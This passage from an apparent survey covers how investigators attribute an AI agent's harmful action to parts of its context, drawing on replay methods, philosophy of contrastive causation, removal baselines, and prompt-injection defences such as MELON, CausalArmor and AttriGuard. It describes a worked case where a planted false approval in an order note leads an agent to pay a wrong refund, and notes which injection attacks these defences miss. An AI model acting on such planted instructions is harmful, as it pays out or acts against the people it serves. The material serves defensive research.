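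Shah tested the rule on a simulated three-step process with a decisive middle step, and the rule identified that step. Shah used a second simulation to test a way of dividing credit between interacting steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that these simulations are the only validation and that Shah does not report how often a replayed agent repeats its recorded actions.

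### Redrawing a decision or correcting it

Redrawing compares what the agent did with what the same agent tends to do in that position. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent's action with a correct one instead. A second model receives the record of a failed run and the right answer. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to each step in turn, and the system re-simulates everything that follows. The method blames the earliest step at which a correction turns failure into success.

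The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the refund. A correction to the first step might have the agent look up the shop's refund policy as well as the order. If that prevents the refund, the first step is to blame under AgenTracer's method and the second under Shah's rule. If the agent never checks the policy on its own, the investigator would never find this fix by redrawing its decisions, however often they did so. Correction is therefore better for finding a fix, but it can lead the investigator to blame a step at which this agent would always have done the same thing.

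A correction can also appear to work by luck. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) proposes three corrections for each step and counts the step as a cause if any of them produces success. Suppose an investigator did this with live re-runs of the refund case. A useless correction to the first step would still leave a 40% chance of no refund, so the chance that at least one of three useless corrections appeared to work would be 1 − 0.60³, or about 78%. Bonagiri and colleagues avoided this problem in their coding tests by re-executing the programs deterministically. They relied on predictions of the outcome for their other three sets of tasks.

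In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-ran 54 successful web tasks three times each without any correction, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed. Some failed tasks also succeeded by chance when re-run. In one, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. They never obtained the weather records, but in a re-run without correction they estimated 30% from general knowledge and the evaluator accepted the answer. Canale and Soulis guard against this kind of luck by subtracting the agent's success rate without the repair.

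### Holding the randomness fixed

Some researchers try to keep the random draws from the original run and change only the input text. If this works, it shows what would have happened in that run, whereas ordinary re-runs show only how often an outcome occurs.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses a sampling method called Gumbel-max. At each step, the software adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. Each token is still chosen with the probability the model gives it, but the randomness is now in a separate list of numbers. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, change the text, and apply the same numbers to the new probabilities. Restarting from the same seed isn't enough, because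 a text of a different length would match the random numbers with the wrong tokens.

Gumbel-max keeps the original token unless some other token has become relatively more likely. For example, if the model chose token A over B when A's probability was 0.6, and the edit raises A's probability to 0.7, the model chooses A again. But small changes can add up over a long text. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then renamed her Maeve and replayed the rest with the same random numbers. The new story began almost identically, but at the end the captain was reunited with a lost love instead of alone and full of regret. If changing an irrelevant name can change a story's ending, an edit to an agent's context could cause harm in some runs and prevent it in others. This is another reason to doubt monotonicity.

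*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) covers cases in which nobody saved the random numbers. Its method draws new ones consistent with the text the model actually wrote, which requires access to the model's probabilities. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) extends the idea to an agent that configures a mobile network. Its method reuses the agent's random numbers and uses a simulator to infer the network's hidden conditions. In 100 tests, the average error in predicting the network's throughput under a changed instruction was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the whole system.

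These methods all depend on an assumption about how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose the refund depends on one token, "pay" or "refuse", and that "pay" has a probability of 0.60 with the order note and 0.30 without it. One sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and pays if the number is below the probability of "pay". Numbers below 0.30 lead to payment either way, so deleting the note prevents half the payments and PN is 0.50. A second sampler assigns the lower part of the range to the more probable token. It pays on numbers below 0.60 with the note and refuses on numbers below 0.70 without it, so deleting the note turns every payment into a refusal and PN is 1.

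Both samplers have the same harm rates, so no number of ordinary re-runs could distinguish them. Their answers are the lowest and highest that Tian and Pearl's bounds allow. Gumbel-max would give 0.50 here, but that figure applies to the actual refund only if the agent's software used Gumbel-max or something equivalent. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel-max by its simplicity and its long use in models of human decision-making, but a given company may use a different sampler.

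Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that the same token can stand for different actions in different contexts. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion and option 2 had been to confront the animal. Holding the randomness fixed makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, so its choice to hide from the bear is treated as evidence that it would have confronted the lion.

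Their solution is to label each action by its meaning, such as "cautious" or "courageous". They infer which label the agent would have chosen in the new situation and pick an action that fits. They tested this on 250 short biographies by altering a model so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and 4% with theirs. However, they had chosen profession as the label to preserve, so the result mainly confirms that the method works as designed. An investigator would also have to choose labels, and labelling actions as "pays or doesn't pay" could give a different answer about the same refund than labelling them as "trusts or checks the note".

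### What a re-run needs

To re-run an incident, investigators must be able to return to the moment before the harmful action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says this requires at least a saved transcript of the messages and a snapshot of the file system. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, add random seeds, since the text alone can't restore an agent's hidden state.

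Investigators also need the same model. *NovaFabric* (2026) warns that re-running a prompt a month later is a new experiment, because companies change the models they host. Outsiders may have no access to the model, which was a problem after the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

Live services change too. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, deal with this by recording each call to a model or tool, then returning the recorded results for some calls while others run live. A recorded result is reliable only if it depended only on the recorded request, which isn't true of a tool that reads a clock or a changing database. A tool that can destroy data needs an isolated copy of the system to work on.

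A changed input may also lead the agent to make a request that it didn't make in the original run, so there is no recorded answer to return. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit rule for handling such requests. It also calls for resetting the simulated environment between attempts, because otherwise the refund might already have gone out when the second run starts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using a language model to simulate the missing answers. The run can then continue, but the simulated answers are new inputs that can also affect what the agent does.

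The edit has to be consistent with the rest of the agent's environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that an investigator may correct the agent's history but leave the surrounding system in its damaged state. In the refund case, an investigator might replace the false note in the transcript but forget the copy in the shop's records. If the agent looks up the order again, it will still read the false note.

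Even a careful replay may not reproduce the incident. Luan and colleagues studied 536 failures by groups of agents on web tasks, with the temperature set to zero. Restarting from the beginning reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to the point of failure raised this to 81%, and the improvement was largest in runs with many steps to replay.

An investigator should therefore first replay the incident unedited and compare the replay with the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show why comparing replays with each other isn't enough. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed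 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, every copy matched the original. The final score was the same throughout, so comparing outcomes alone would have missed the error.

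## Contrast: why this action rather than another

A faithful replay gives an investigator reliable harm rates, but the investigator may still be asking a vague question. Someone who asks why the agent refunded $900 could be asking why it didn't refuse, pass the case to a human, or refund less. The action the agent might have taken instead is called the foil. It is easy to confuse with the baseline, which is an alternative to the text the agent read.

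### Questions with a foil

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and defines the question by three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

A why-question has a topic P, which is the fact we want explained, a contrast class X, which is a set of alternatives that includes P, and a relevance relation R, which specifies the kind of reason we want, such as an earlier event or a motive. For example, if we ask why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple, but if we ask why he ate it rather than refusing to eat, we need his motive. The question presupposes that the topic is true and the rest of the contrast class is false, so we can't ask why an agent issued a refund rather than escalating if it did both.

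According to *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, Alan Garfinkel arrived at the same idea independently in the early 1980s. His best-known example is a story, probably apocryphal, in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living. Sutton's answer is true, but it takes for granted that he robs something and explains only why he chooses banks rather than, say, grocery stores.

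Agents act partly by chance, so an answer may do no more than make the action more likely relative to its foil. Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it shifts probability towards the event being explained and away from the alternatives. He notes that an answer can do this even while making the event less probable. In his schematic example, an event starts with a probability of 0.099, the same as nine others, and ends at 0.090, by which point every alternative is far less probable.

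An agent could show the same pattern. Suppose it pays a claim in 65% of runs, escalates in 25% and refuses in 10%. When it reads a notice that the human team is away for the weekend, it pays in 60%, refuses in 40% and never escalates. The notice explains why the agent paid rather than escalated, even though its effect on payment is −0.05, which suggests that it slightly discouraged payment.

### Lipton's difference condition

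A foil also narrows the causes worth mentioning. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, borrows an example from Hart and Honoré in which a peasant blames a famine in India on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to store food. Lipton thinks the two have different foils. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why there was one in India rather than in other countries.

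Lipton's difference condition sets out what a contrastive answer must contain. To explain why P rather than Q, we have to cite:

- something that brought P about, and
- the fact that nothing corresponding to it occurred in the history of not-Q.

Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones doesn't. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the difference if Jones never had syphilis, but not if Jones had it too. Lewis had proposed a looser condition, which requires only a cause of P (Smith's paresis) that would not have been a cause of Q (Jones's paresis) if Q had happened. Smith's syphilis meets that condition even when Jones is also infected, because Smith's infection would not have caused Jones's paresis.

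Lipton doesn't settle what counts as "corresponding" or what to do when two cases differ in several ways. He also concedes that the condition works smoothly only with two actual cases to compare, and an incident usually supplies just one. A second run from the same context doesn't help. In the refund case, 40% of such re-runs end without the wrong refund, but nothing in the context can explain why they differ from the run that paid, because the difference lies in the random draws.

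Investigators can instead edit the agent's saved context, re-run it, and compare the result with the original incident. This comes close to what Lipton describes as the experiment we would really like to perform. He argues that when we ask why Smith fell ill and Jones did not, we are usually using Jones as a stand-in for a Smith who never fell ill.

### One refund, three foils

We need to know what else the agent does to see how the foil matters in the refund case. Suppose the order was for a $900 laptop and a $90 keyboard, and the customer complained at length about the laptop. The $900 column below repeats the earlier harm rates for deletion, and the other columns are new. The last row shows the results of replacing the complaint with an equally long one about the keyboard, a change of about 40 words.

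| Context | Refund $900 | Refuse | Escalate | Refund $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Order note deleted | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| System prompt deleted | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Message deleted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Complaint about the keyboard | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The false line about pre-approval in the order note is a good explanation of why the agent refunded $900 rather than refusing, since deleting the note raises refusals from 20% to 50%. Deleting the system prompt leaves refusals at 20%, so it doesn't help explain that choice.

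If we ask why the agent refunded rather than escalated, the two inputs swap roles. Deleting the system prompt, with its instruction to resolve complaints "quickly", raises the escalation rate by 15 percentage points, while deleting the note doesn't change it. Neither input helps explain why the agent refunded $900 rather than $90, because the amount depends on which product the customer complained about.

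The effects calculated earlier don't show these differences because their foil was the broadest possible one, any outcome except the wrong refund. With that foil, deleting the note has twice the effect of deleting the system prompt. But an operator who wants to know why no human saw the case should look at the prompt.

Deleting the customer's message has the largest effect, 0.60, but doesn't help us answer any of the three questions. Without a message, the agent has nothing to refund, refuse or escalate, and only asks how it can help. The customer's request is part of the history of both the refund and every foil, so it fails Lipton's condition. To see that the message affects the amount, we have to use a different baseline, the complaint about the keyboard. The foil therefore restricts the choice of baseline, because the replacement has to make the foil more likely.

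The foil doesn't determine the baseline, though. The three investigators who each blamed a different input all had the same foil, no wrong refund. They disagreed only about what to put in each input's place.

### Causation with four terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes theories that add an alternative to the effect, theories that add one to the cause, and a theory by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer that adds both. Schaffer (2010), in *Contrastive causation in the law*, gives causal claims this form:

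c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*

The claim that c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\* is typically true if and only if e\* would have occurred if c\* had occurred. For an agent, c is the actual input, c\* the baseline, e the harmful action and e\* the foil. "The message rather than no message caused a refund of $900 rather than $90" fails this test, because without a message the agent refunds nothing. The claim passes if the baseline is instead a complaint about the keyboard, because the agent would then have refunded $90. If the agent's actions are partly random, we can ask how much more often the foil occurs with the baseline than with the actual input.

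Some philosophers reply that causation itself relates only two events, and that the contrasts are part of how people talk about it. Investigators don't have to settle this dispute, because they should state the contrasts either way.

### Miller's structural account

The computer scientist Tim Miller added the foil to structural equations. As McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, restate his definition, the pair ⟨X = x, X = x′⟩ is a contrastive cause of the fact φ rather than the foil ψ if it meets five conditions:

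- CC1: X = x is all or part of an actual cause of φ.
- CC2: ψ did not happen.
- CC3: we can set some of the model's variables so that X = x′ becomes all or part of an actual cause of ψ.
- CC4: every variable in X has a different value in x′ than in x.
- CC5: the pair is maximal, so we can't add another variable without breaking one of the other conditions.

"Actual cause" here can have the Halpern-Pearl meaning. To try the definition on the refund, we need an agent that doesn't act by chance. Let N be 1 if the note contains the false approval, S be 1 if the system prompt asks for speed, and M be the product in the complaint, either the laptop or the keyboard. The agent's action A is then:

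- A = refuse, if N = 0;
- A = escalate, if N = 1 and S = 0;
- A = refund the price of M, if N = 1 and S = 1.

In the incident, N and S were both 1 and M was the laptop. Changing any one of them would have prevented the $900 refund, so all three are actual causes. Each foil then selects one. If the foil is refusal, only N qualifies, because in this model neither S = 0 nor a complaint about the keyboard can cause a refusal. If the foil is escalation, only S qualifies, and if it is a $90 refund, only M does.

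This result depends on which values the model allows M to take. Suppose M can also be "no message", in which case the agent does nothing. A complaint about the keyboard can now be a cause of a refusal, since without a complaint there would be nothing to refuse. By Miller's definition, the message becomes a contrastive cause whichever of the three foils we choose. Investigators can avoid this by modelling the existence of a request separately from its subject.

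Miller also defined contrastive explanation, which takes account of what the listener already believes. McAreavey and Liu found that this definition inherits faults from an early account of explanation by Halpern and Pearl. In the forest fire example, either lightning or a dropped match could start the fire, and the listener has no idea what happened. Lightning is an obvious explanation, but the early account yields none. In a variant where the match also needs spilled benzine, "lightning" doesn't count as an explanation under that account, but "lightning and no match" does. McAreavey and Liu propose two repairs based on later definitions.

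### Selecting "the" cause

Investigators often want to name a single cause, even when many conditions were necessary. *A Disease by any other Name* starts from the work of Germund Hesslow, who separated the question of whether something is a cause from the question of why people select it as "the" cause. He argued that the selection depends on a comparison: people are explaining why one case differs from others, so they ignore the conditions that all the cases share. A barn fire needs both oxygen and a spark, for example, but people name the spark because barns that aren't burning have oxygen too.

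Lactose intolerance shows how changing the comparison changes which cause we select. People with the condition fall ill because they drink milk and because they produce too little lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. This biology is the same in every population, but where nearly everyone digests milk, the patient differs from others in lacking the enzyme, so the illness looks genetic. Where nearly everyone lacks the enzyme, the patient differs in having drunk milk, so the illness looks dietary.

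We can do the same with the refund. All the shop's other conversations have the same system prompt, so comparing this one with them identifies the false note as the difference. But suppose another shop's agent read the same false note, had a system prompt without the word "quickly", and rarely paid. If we compare the first shop's agent with that one, the difference is the system prompt.

In *Causal Control*, Ross reports a long-standing consensus among philosophers that causal selection has no objective basis. Ross disputes this for diseases, arguing that people select causes by the type of control each cause offers over the disease, which is partly an objective matter. Applied to agents, this standard would favour different inputs for different people. For instance, an operator can rewrite the system prompt but can only screen what customers write.

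### Does the investigator pick the culprit?

If selection depends on a comparison, investigators may seem free to blame whomever they like. The objection runs as follows:

1. Which input gets the blame depends on the baseline.
2. The baseline depends on the question.
3. The investigator picks the question.
4. Therefore, the investigator picks the culprit.

The refund case partly supports the first premise. The relative ranking of the message and the system prompt can change with the baseline, but the order note ranks first or second under all three. An investigator hired by whoever wrote the false line could therefore choose a baseline that lowers the note's rank, but couldn't clear it of blame.

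The second premise understates the problem. The question narrows the choice of baseline but doesn't settle it, so investigators keep some freedom even when someone else has set the question. But the premises don't fully support the conclusion, since blaming an input doesn't establish that its writer did anything wrong.

The usual reply is that the answer is objective once the question is fixed. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, give an example from guinea pig genetics. Animals with the gene pairs BB and Bb are black, and those with bb are white. For a black animal with BB, having BB rather than bb is a cause of its colour, but having BB rather than Bb is not. Both facts hold whatever the geneticist is interested in. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, similarly argues that the mistake in searching for "the" objective causal relation is to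 assume there is only one, not to assume it is objective. On this view, the three investigators of the refund each reported a different fact.

The reply rebuts the charge that investigators invent their results, because anyone with the saved context can delete the order note, re-run the agent and check whether the harm rate falls to 0.30, no matter who is paying for the work. The reply helps much less when the parties disagree about which fact to report.

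Weber and De Bal discuss Schaffer's example of a lifeguard who naps on duty while a boy drowns. Napping rather than paying attention caused the death, but napping rather than going off to smoke a cigarette presumably did not, since the boy would have drowned either way. The lifeguard's lawyer could truthfully say that napping rather than smoking didn't cause the death, just as Sutton could truthfully tell the priest where the money was.

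The shop's operator can do something similar by pointing out that its system prompt had no effect compared with its ordinary one. This is trivially true, because the actual prompt is the ordinary one. Someone hostile to the customer can reply, just as truthfully, that there would have been no refund without the customer's message. Either party misleads people if it says only that an input was or wasn't the cause, without stating the comparison.

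Making everyone state their foil and baseline exposes this trick, but it doesn't settle which comparison should count. Investigators need some standard besides the causal facts to decide that. Schaffer argues that courts compare what the defendant did with lawful conduct, which excludes the cigarette. Broadbent (2009) concludes in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* that even what counts as a factual cause is partly a legal question.

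People can also disagree about the standard of comparison. A speeding driver is normally liable only if the accident would not have happened at the legal speed. Because this can be hard to prove, Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, proposes asking whether the accident would have happened if the driver had not been driving at all. A speeding driver who would have hit a pedestrian even at the legal speed escapes liability under the usual rule but not under Shavell's. Shavell defends the change as a way to discourage negligence among drivers in general, rather than by appeal to the parties in one crash.

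Investigators of an agent can get some of the same protection by fixing the foil and the baseline before they see any re-runs. The protection is incomplete because an operator often knows in advance which inputs never vary and can predict which baseline will clear it of blame.

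## The null baseline: taking the input away

Investigators who want to fix their baseline in advance often choose the simplest one, the null baseline, which removes the input. They still have to decide what, if anything, to put in its place.

### Four ways to remove an input

Investigators usually do one of four things:

- Delete: they cut the text out and close the gap.
- Blank: they keep the input's place in the context but leave it empty, as if a lookup had returned no text.
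- Mask: they put in a marker, such as "[content withheld]", which shows that something was there.
- Fill: they put in harmless text that has nothing to do with the task.

Neutral filler differs from the typical baseline because it is meant to contain nothing relevant, whereas an ordinary order note contains information about the order.

These methods can give different answers. Suppose we try all four on the false order note in the refund case. The first row below repeats the earlier figure for deletion. The last column is the probability of necessity (PN), assuming that the note never prevents a refund.

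| What the agent reads instead of the note | Harm rate | Effect | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deleted) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| An empty result | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| "[content withheld]" | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| A paragraph about the shop's opening hours | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

In this example, the agent takes an empty result to mean that nothing on record counts against the refund, so it pays more often than after deletion, while the marker makes it cautious. The note is more likely than not to have been necessary for the refund only when the marker is used, so a report that just says "we removed the note" leaves out how it was removed, which affects the conclusion.

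Researchers faced this choice before AI agents existed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 methods for explaining a model's output all work by removing parts of the input. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results. Most of the models needed a value for every part of the input, so researchers had to simulate removal by setting numbers to zero, painting pixels grey, blurring images, or averaging over many possible values. A language model accepts text of almost any length, so an investigator can actually delete a paragraph.

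The form of removal still affects results in recent work. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests methods for finding which values inside a language model matter to its output. Some methods did well when tested by swapping in values from another input, but much worse when tested by setting the values to zero.

### Leave-one-out

The standard procedure is leave-one-out, in which the investigator removes each input in turn and keeps all the others. If C is the full context and X is one input, then

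effect of X = harm rate with C − harm rate with C without X

In the refund case, the effects under deletion were 0.60 for the message, 0.30 for the order note and 0.15 for the system prompt. They add up to 1.05, which is more than the harm rate of 0.60, so they are not shares of the blame.

Researchers often use a version with logarithms, because they can calculate it without repeated runs. For a particular action Y, such as the exact text of a payment command, the influence of X is

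Δ = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

The model computes the probability of a given text as it reads it, so each term takes one pass. If we treat the refund as a single action, the order note has an influence of log(0.60/0.30), or about 0.69, and the system prompt about 0.29. The message has an infinite influence because the harm rate falls to zero without it, though a real model would give a very small probability and so a large but finite influence. For any one action, the two formulas rank the inputs in the same order. But the logarithmic version measures the probability of one exact wording, so it can show a large change when the agent still pays the refund and only words the command differently.

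### Reasons to use it

An investigator can delete the order note without deciding what an ordinary note is. To replace it with an ordinary one, the investigator has to decide which notes count as ordinary, and the parties may disagree. A newly opened shop may have no ordinary notes to use.

Deleting inputs one at a time also takes little compute. With 30 re-runs per condition, the refund case takes 120 runs, 30 with the full context and 30 for each of the three deletions. Twenty inputs would take 630 runs, and testing every pair as well would take thousands more. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) works out how many model calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out effects at once, provided the effects are stable in a certain sense.

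Finally, deletion suits the most basic question about an input, whether it contributed anything. Covert and colleagues trace this reasoning to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that a factor is part of the cause if the outcome occurs with it but not in an otherwise identical case without it. Psychologists find that people reason about causes in the same way, by imagining what would have happened without an event.

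### The user's request nearly always comes first

The customer's message ranks first under deletion because the agent never pays the refund without it, but the same is true of every refund the shop was right to make. The size of the effect shows only what we already knew, that the agent was working on a task someone had given it.

In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found that when nobody had tampered with the tool results, the user's request influenced consequential actions, such as sending money, more than any single tool result did. They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office and messaging tasks.

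Investigators can partly avoid the problem by removing smaller pieces. They might keep the customer's request for a refund and delete only the angry paragraph that follows it. That could show whether the complaint's tone mattered, which deleting the whole message can't. But they must then decide where the request ends, and dividing the message differently can give a different result.

### Contexts with a hole in them

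Deleting part of the context may leave an input unlike anything in the model's training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. If the agent then behaves differently, the cause may be the unusual context rather than the loss of the information in the deleted text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this with a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, a researcher replaces it with a mask token and sees how the output changes. But the model never saw the mask token during this training, so its response depends largely on accidents such as its random initial weights. Every importance score therefore partly reflects those accidents.

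They don't deny that the replacement caused the change in output. They object that people expect an importance score to show what the model learned from its data, and here it shows something else. So deletion reliably shows an investigator what the agent does with a gap in its context, but the agent may never encounter such a gap in real use.

Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removal matters. They trained ten copies of BERT and ten of RoBERTa, both language models, on each of two text-classification tasks, then removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways and measured accuracy. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10 percentage points less accurate when they replaced the words' internal representations with zeros than when they replaced the words themselves with the mask token. Deleting the words from the text made RoBERTa up to 5 points less accurate than hiding them from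 the model's attention mechanism.

Training the models on texts with words missing as well almost eliminated these differences and raised accuracy on such texts by up to 23 points. An investigator can't use this solution, because a retrained agent is no longer the agent that did the harm.

BERT and RoBERTa are small models from 2018 and 2019, and a modern model probably copes better with a missing sentence. But removing a whole input can still leave an agent with a strange context. According to *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), when the user's task is removed and only the results of earlier tool calls remain, the model may treat those results as examples to imitate and make plausible but arbitrary tool calls of its own.

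One check is to make the same deletion in harmless runs. If deleting an ordinary order note also changes what the agent does, some of the change in the refund case may not be due to the false line.

### No blank is neutral

Masks and filler can avoid an obvious gap, but they add content of their own. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) acknowledges that every way of masking has a weakness, but uses a mask token, so that "He is a green hand" becomes "He is a [MASK] hand". It describes this as a clean baseline that introduces nothing unfamiliar, which is doubtful for most models that run agents. Unlike BERT, which learned by filling in masked words, a model that learned by predicting the next word may rarely have seen such a token.

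Neutral filler has a similar problem. As a harmless replacement for the user's task, Zhu and colleagues used a "task-neutral" prompt that tells the model to summarise the content it receives and carry out any instructions it finds there. This suits their purpose of exposing planted instructions, but it means the prompt isn't neutral about whether the model should follow them.

In their tests, having a replacement prompt for the user's task mattered more than how it was worded. Their defence let through 6 of 629 attacks with the original replacement and between 6 and 9 with four alternatives, including requests to translate the content or check its grammar. When they deleted the task without replacing it, the defence let through 17.

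Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, argue that whether an input is neutral depends on the decision someone makes with the model's output. If a bank rejects applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 50%, a neutral input is one that puts the prediction at exactly 50%. A bank with a threshold of 20% would need a different neutral input for the same model. On this view, an empty text is neutral only if it puts the output at the decision threshold, and nobody has reason to expect an empty order note to do that in the refund case.

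### Causes that deletion can't find

Suppose the agent would have refused the $900 refund if its system prompt had required human approval above $500, but the operator never wrote that rule. The investigator can't delete a missing rule, so the harm rate stays at 0.60 and the rule's measured effect is zero, even though it would have prevented the harm. Similarly, Izzo and colleagues note that if a model's inputs record whether things are present (1) or absent (0), an all-zero baseline gives every absent thing a contribution of zero. The investigator can identify the omission as a cause only by adding the rule and re-running the agent, and that comparison no longer uses a null baseline.

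Deletion also misses inputs that duplicate one another, such as the two false approvals in the invoice case. An effect near zero can therefore mean either that the input was irrelevant or that something else in the context would have produced the same result.

The model may also have learned the input's content in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends leave-one-out to detect this. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total. With k passages in the context, a passage with a share of at least 1/k counts as real support for the answer. The method attributes the content of the other passages mainly to training. In the invoice case, both false approvals would score zero, so the method would wrongly attribute the finance director's approval mainly to training.

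### Defences that remove inputs while the agent runs

Some defences against prompt injection apply the null baseline before an agent acts, so that software can stop a harmful action. The user's request is normally the main influence on an action, so these defences treat an action as suspicious if it depends little on the request or heavily on something the agent retrieved.

At each step, MELON runs the agent normally and also runs a masked copy without the user's task. The copy receives a task-neutral prompt and all the tool results so far, but not the agent's earlier actions. MELON then converts descriptions of both runs' tool calls into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them. If a call in the normal run closely resembles any call the masked copy has made, MELON stops the agent, because the call appeared even without the user's task.

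Zhu and colleagues tested MELON with GPT-4o on four types of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 16% to 0.2%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with no attack present also fell, from 80% to 68%. MELON raised false alarms in 9 of 97 attack-free tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks are real security risks. But the user did ask for the actions, and removing the user's request can't show whether the agent has been hijacked or is following a list as told.

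MELON also misses attacks that work through what the agent writes to the user, because it compares only tool calls. Such attacks made up 73% of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined.

CausalArmor runs its check only when the agent proposes a consequential action, such as sending a message or changing a file. It removes the user's request and each tool result in turn, then uses the logarithmic formula to compare each tool result's influence on the action with the request's. If a tool result has more influence, another language model rewrites it to remove any instructions. CausalArmor also hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the original result, and the agent then decides again.

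The probabilities the formula needs are often unavailable for commercial models, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. This works well enough to raise an alarm, but the result would be weaker evidence after an incident, because it shows what influenced the smaller model's estimate of the action rather than what influenced the agent.

With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor reduced the success rates of three types of attack on AgentDojo from 5–9% to about 0.1% or less. The agent completed 87% of ordinary tasks, compared with 93% without the defence, and took 22% longer. In DoomArena, a harder test in which the attacker could read the conversation and adapt to it, attack success fell from 89% to 4% and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 71%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing one item at a time can miss effects that appear only when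 several change together. CausalArmor would therefore let through the payment in the invoice case.

*AttriGuard* removes nothing outright. In this defence, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the user's task and the agent's earlier actions, but have another language model rewrite the tool results so that they still inform the agent without directing it. The rewriting has three levels:

- Level 1 turns structured data, which can look like a command, into plain sentences.
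- Level 2 also turns instructions into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
- Level 3 also weakens any reasons that the text gives for acting.

The agent then makes its latest decision again using the rewritten results. AttriGuard allows a proposed tool call if the same call appears again. If only the details differ, a language model checks whether the call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks any call that passes neither test.

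This resembles blurring an image, which Covert and colleagues don't count as true removal because the blurred version still depends on the original. The amount of blurring is also a choice. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, 12% of attacks succeeded at level 1 and none succeeded at levels 2 or 3. The agent completed 76% of ordinary tasks at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 68% at level 3.

He and colleagues rewrite the tool results in the same way whatever call the agent proposes. They also explain why: to remove exactly the words that made a call likely, they would already need to know which words those were, which is what the test is supposed to find out. An investigator has the same reason to choose the form of removal before looking at its results.

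Two of the studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash against AgentDojo's main attack, which allows a rough comparison:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 53.6% | Kim and colleagues |
| MELON | 0.5% | 49.5% | Kim and colleagues |
| CausalArmor | 0.6% | 56.3% | Kim and colleagues |
| None | 33.0% | 57.6% | He and colleagues |
| MELON | 0.2% | 54.4% | He and colleagues |
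| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 67.4% | He and colleagues |

All three defences stop nearly every attack here, and they differ by only a handful of cases. The differences in completed tasks are also uncertain, since each rate comes from fewer than 100 tasks. AttriGuard's score has an advantage because its evaluation excluded the cases that caused MELON the most trouble, which are attacks that work only through the agent's written reply and tasks that hand control to outside text.

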